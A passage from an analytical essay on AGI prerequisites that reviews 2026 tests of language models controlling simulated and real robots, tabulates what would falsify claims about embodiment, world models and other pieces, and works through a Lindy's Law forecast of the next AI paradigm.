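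Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a test of newer models on household and light industrial tasks that used the same type of simulated robot, with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

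The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every episode of playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model reached the goal in every walking episode. On the other six tasks, Astra succeeded in 21 of 60 episodes. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack. No model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

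Real robots have improved quickly too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the robotics company XDOF gave a two-armed robot 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, up from 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also unfolded a T-shirt, which models had failed to do in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks two language models above every specialised robot-control system, but reports that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

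These results count heavily against the order of development that Brooks expected, because systems that were already good at language and mathematics have since gained some control of a body. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes another claim by Brooks, that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way". That claim now looks too strong, but the failures with dishes and laundry involve dexterity, which has long been one of those hard problems.

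The tests don't show that bodily experience is irrelevant to intelligence, because the models learned from human writing, some of it by people who program robots. Success in simulation also doesn't mean that a robot is ready for housework. Williams (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that GPT-6 Astra had to pause for seconds to work out its next movement and is far too large to run on board a robot.

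Particular senses may matter less than experts expect. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges says he expected that inserting a key would require force sensors. A company's robots did it with cameras alone, after people had demonstrated such tasks hundreds of times by remote control. Patel argues that hardware can't be the main obstacle, because people quickly learn to operate existing robots remotely. He thinks a machine that learned as people do would largely solve robotics. If he is right, embodiment is part of the learning problem rather than a separate missing piece.

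### What would show each claim wrong

| Candidate | How strong the claim is | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Necessary, according to Patel, but no longer sufficient | Models with fixed weights and written notes automate nearly all knowledge work |
| Data efficiency | Necessary, on Bach's view of intelligence | Models that need huge training sets still learn new jobs from a few examples |
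| World models | Necessary, according to LeCun | A language model with no separate world model handles unfamiliar physical tasks as well as people do |
| Symbols joined to learning | Necessary but not sufficient, according to Marcus | A network without outside software stays accurate on long, unfamiliar problems |
| Reliability | Necessary; a new method may or may not be | Error rates fall to human levels with more of the present training |
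| Embodiment | Necessary and nearly sufficient, in Brooks's early work | A system that has never had a body does the full range of intellectual tasks |

The humanoid test is relevant to data efficiency as well as embodiment, because it included only five practice scenes. It is only a partial counterexample, since the models did badly on several of the tasks.

Most of these claims are only that a piece is necessary, which makes them weaker than the ones Simon or Lenat made. AGI can't arrive before a necessary piece does, but it could still arrive long after.

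### Whether a new paradigm means a long wait

Sceptics often argue that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander accepted the premise for the sake of argument but rejected the conclusion. His essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something can be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The transformer appeared in 2017, nine years earlier, so the rule gives a median wait of nine years for an equally important advance.

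The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the interval between two advances. Let f be the fraction of the interval that has passed, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The whole interval is then T/f years long, and the remaining wait is longer than t years only if f is less than T/(T + t). So

P(wait longer than t) = T/(T + t).

With T = 9, the probability that the advance has not come after nine years is 9/18, or one half. After three years it is 9/12, so the chance that the advance comes within three years is one in four. The distribution has a long tail, with a 10 per cent chance of waiting more than 81 years.

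But the present may not be a random moment. People are asking about the next paradigm because the last one succeeded, and they know much more than how long ago it appeared. The rule also works badly just after an advance, when it predicts another almost immediately. And when a forecast fails, the rule only gives a later date. If nothing new has appeared by 2035, the median wait will be another eighteen years.

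The choice of landmark matters even more. Alexander considers the transformer and deep learning, but his own list of landmarks would support very different answers:

| Landmark | Years before 2026 | One-in-four chance within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
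| Multi-layer networks, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

The estimate is also for the next major advance, which may not be the one needed for AGI. If there is an even chance that it is, the chance of getting the needed advance within three years falls from one in four to about one in eight.

Alexander anticipated two other objections. One is that researchers find the easy ideas first. He replied that the number of researchers usually grows fast enough to compensate, and that AI will soon add to it. The other is that a new idea takes years to develop, as the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT suggest. He attributed most of that delay to building up computing power, which companies now have.

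The second reply is less convincing if a new method needs different hardware or data. Patel notes that even on existing hardware, it took about two years to get from GPT-4 to o1, though training a model on problems with checkable answers seems like a simple idea. Patel also expects the growth in computing power to slow after 2030, which would make each later year less likely to bring AGI.

These objections undermine the nine-year figure more than they undermine Alexander's argument. He needs only a reasonable chance of a short wait, and the last two landmarks on his list came five and two years after the ones before them. But 43 years passed between multi-layer networks and modern deep learning, so the list can't rule out a long wait either.
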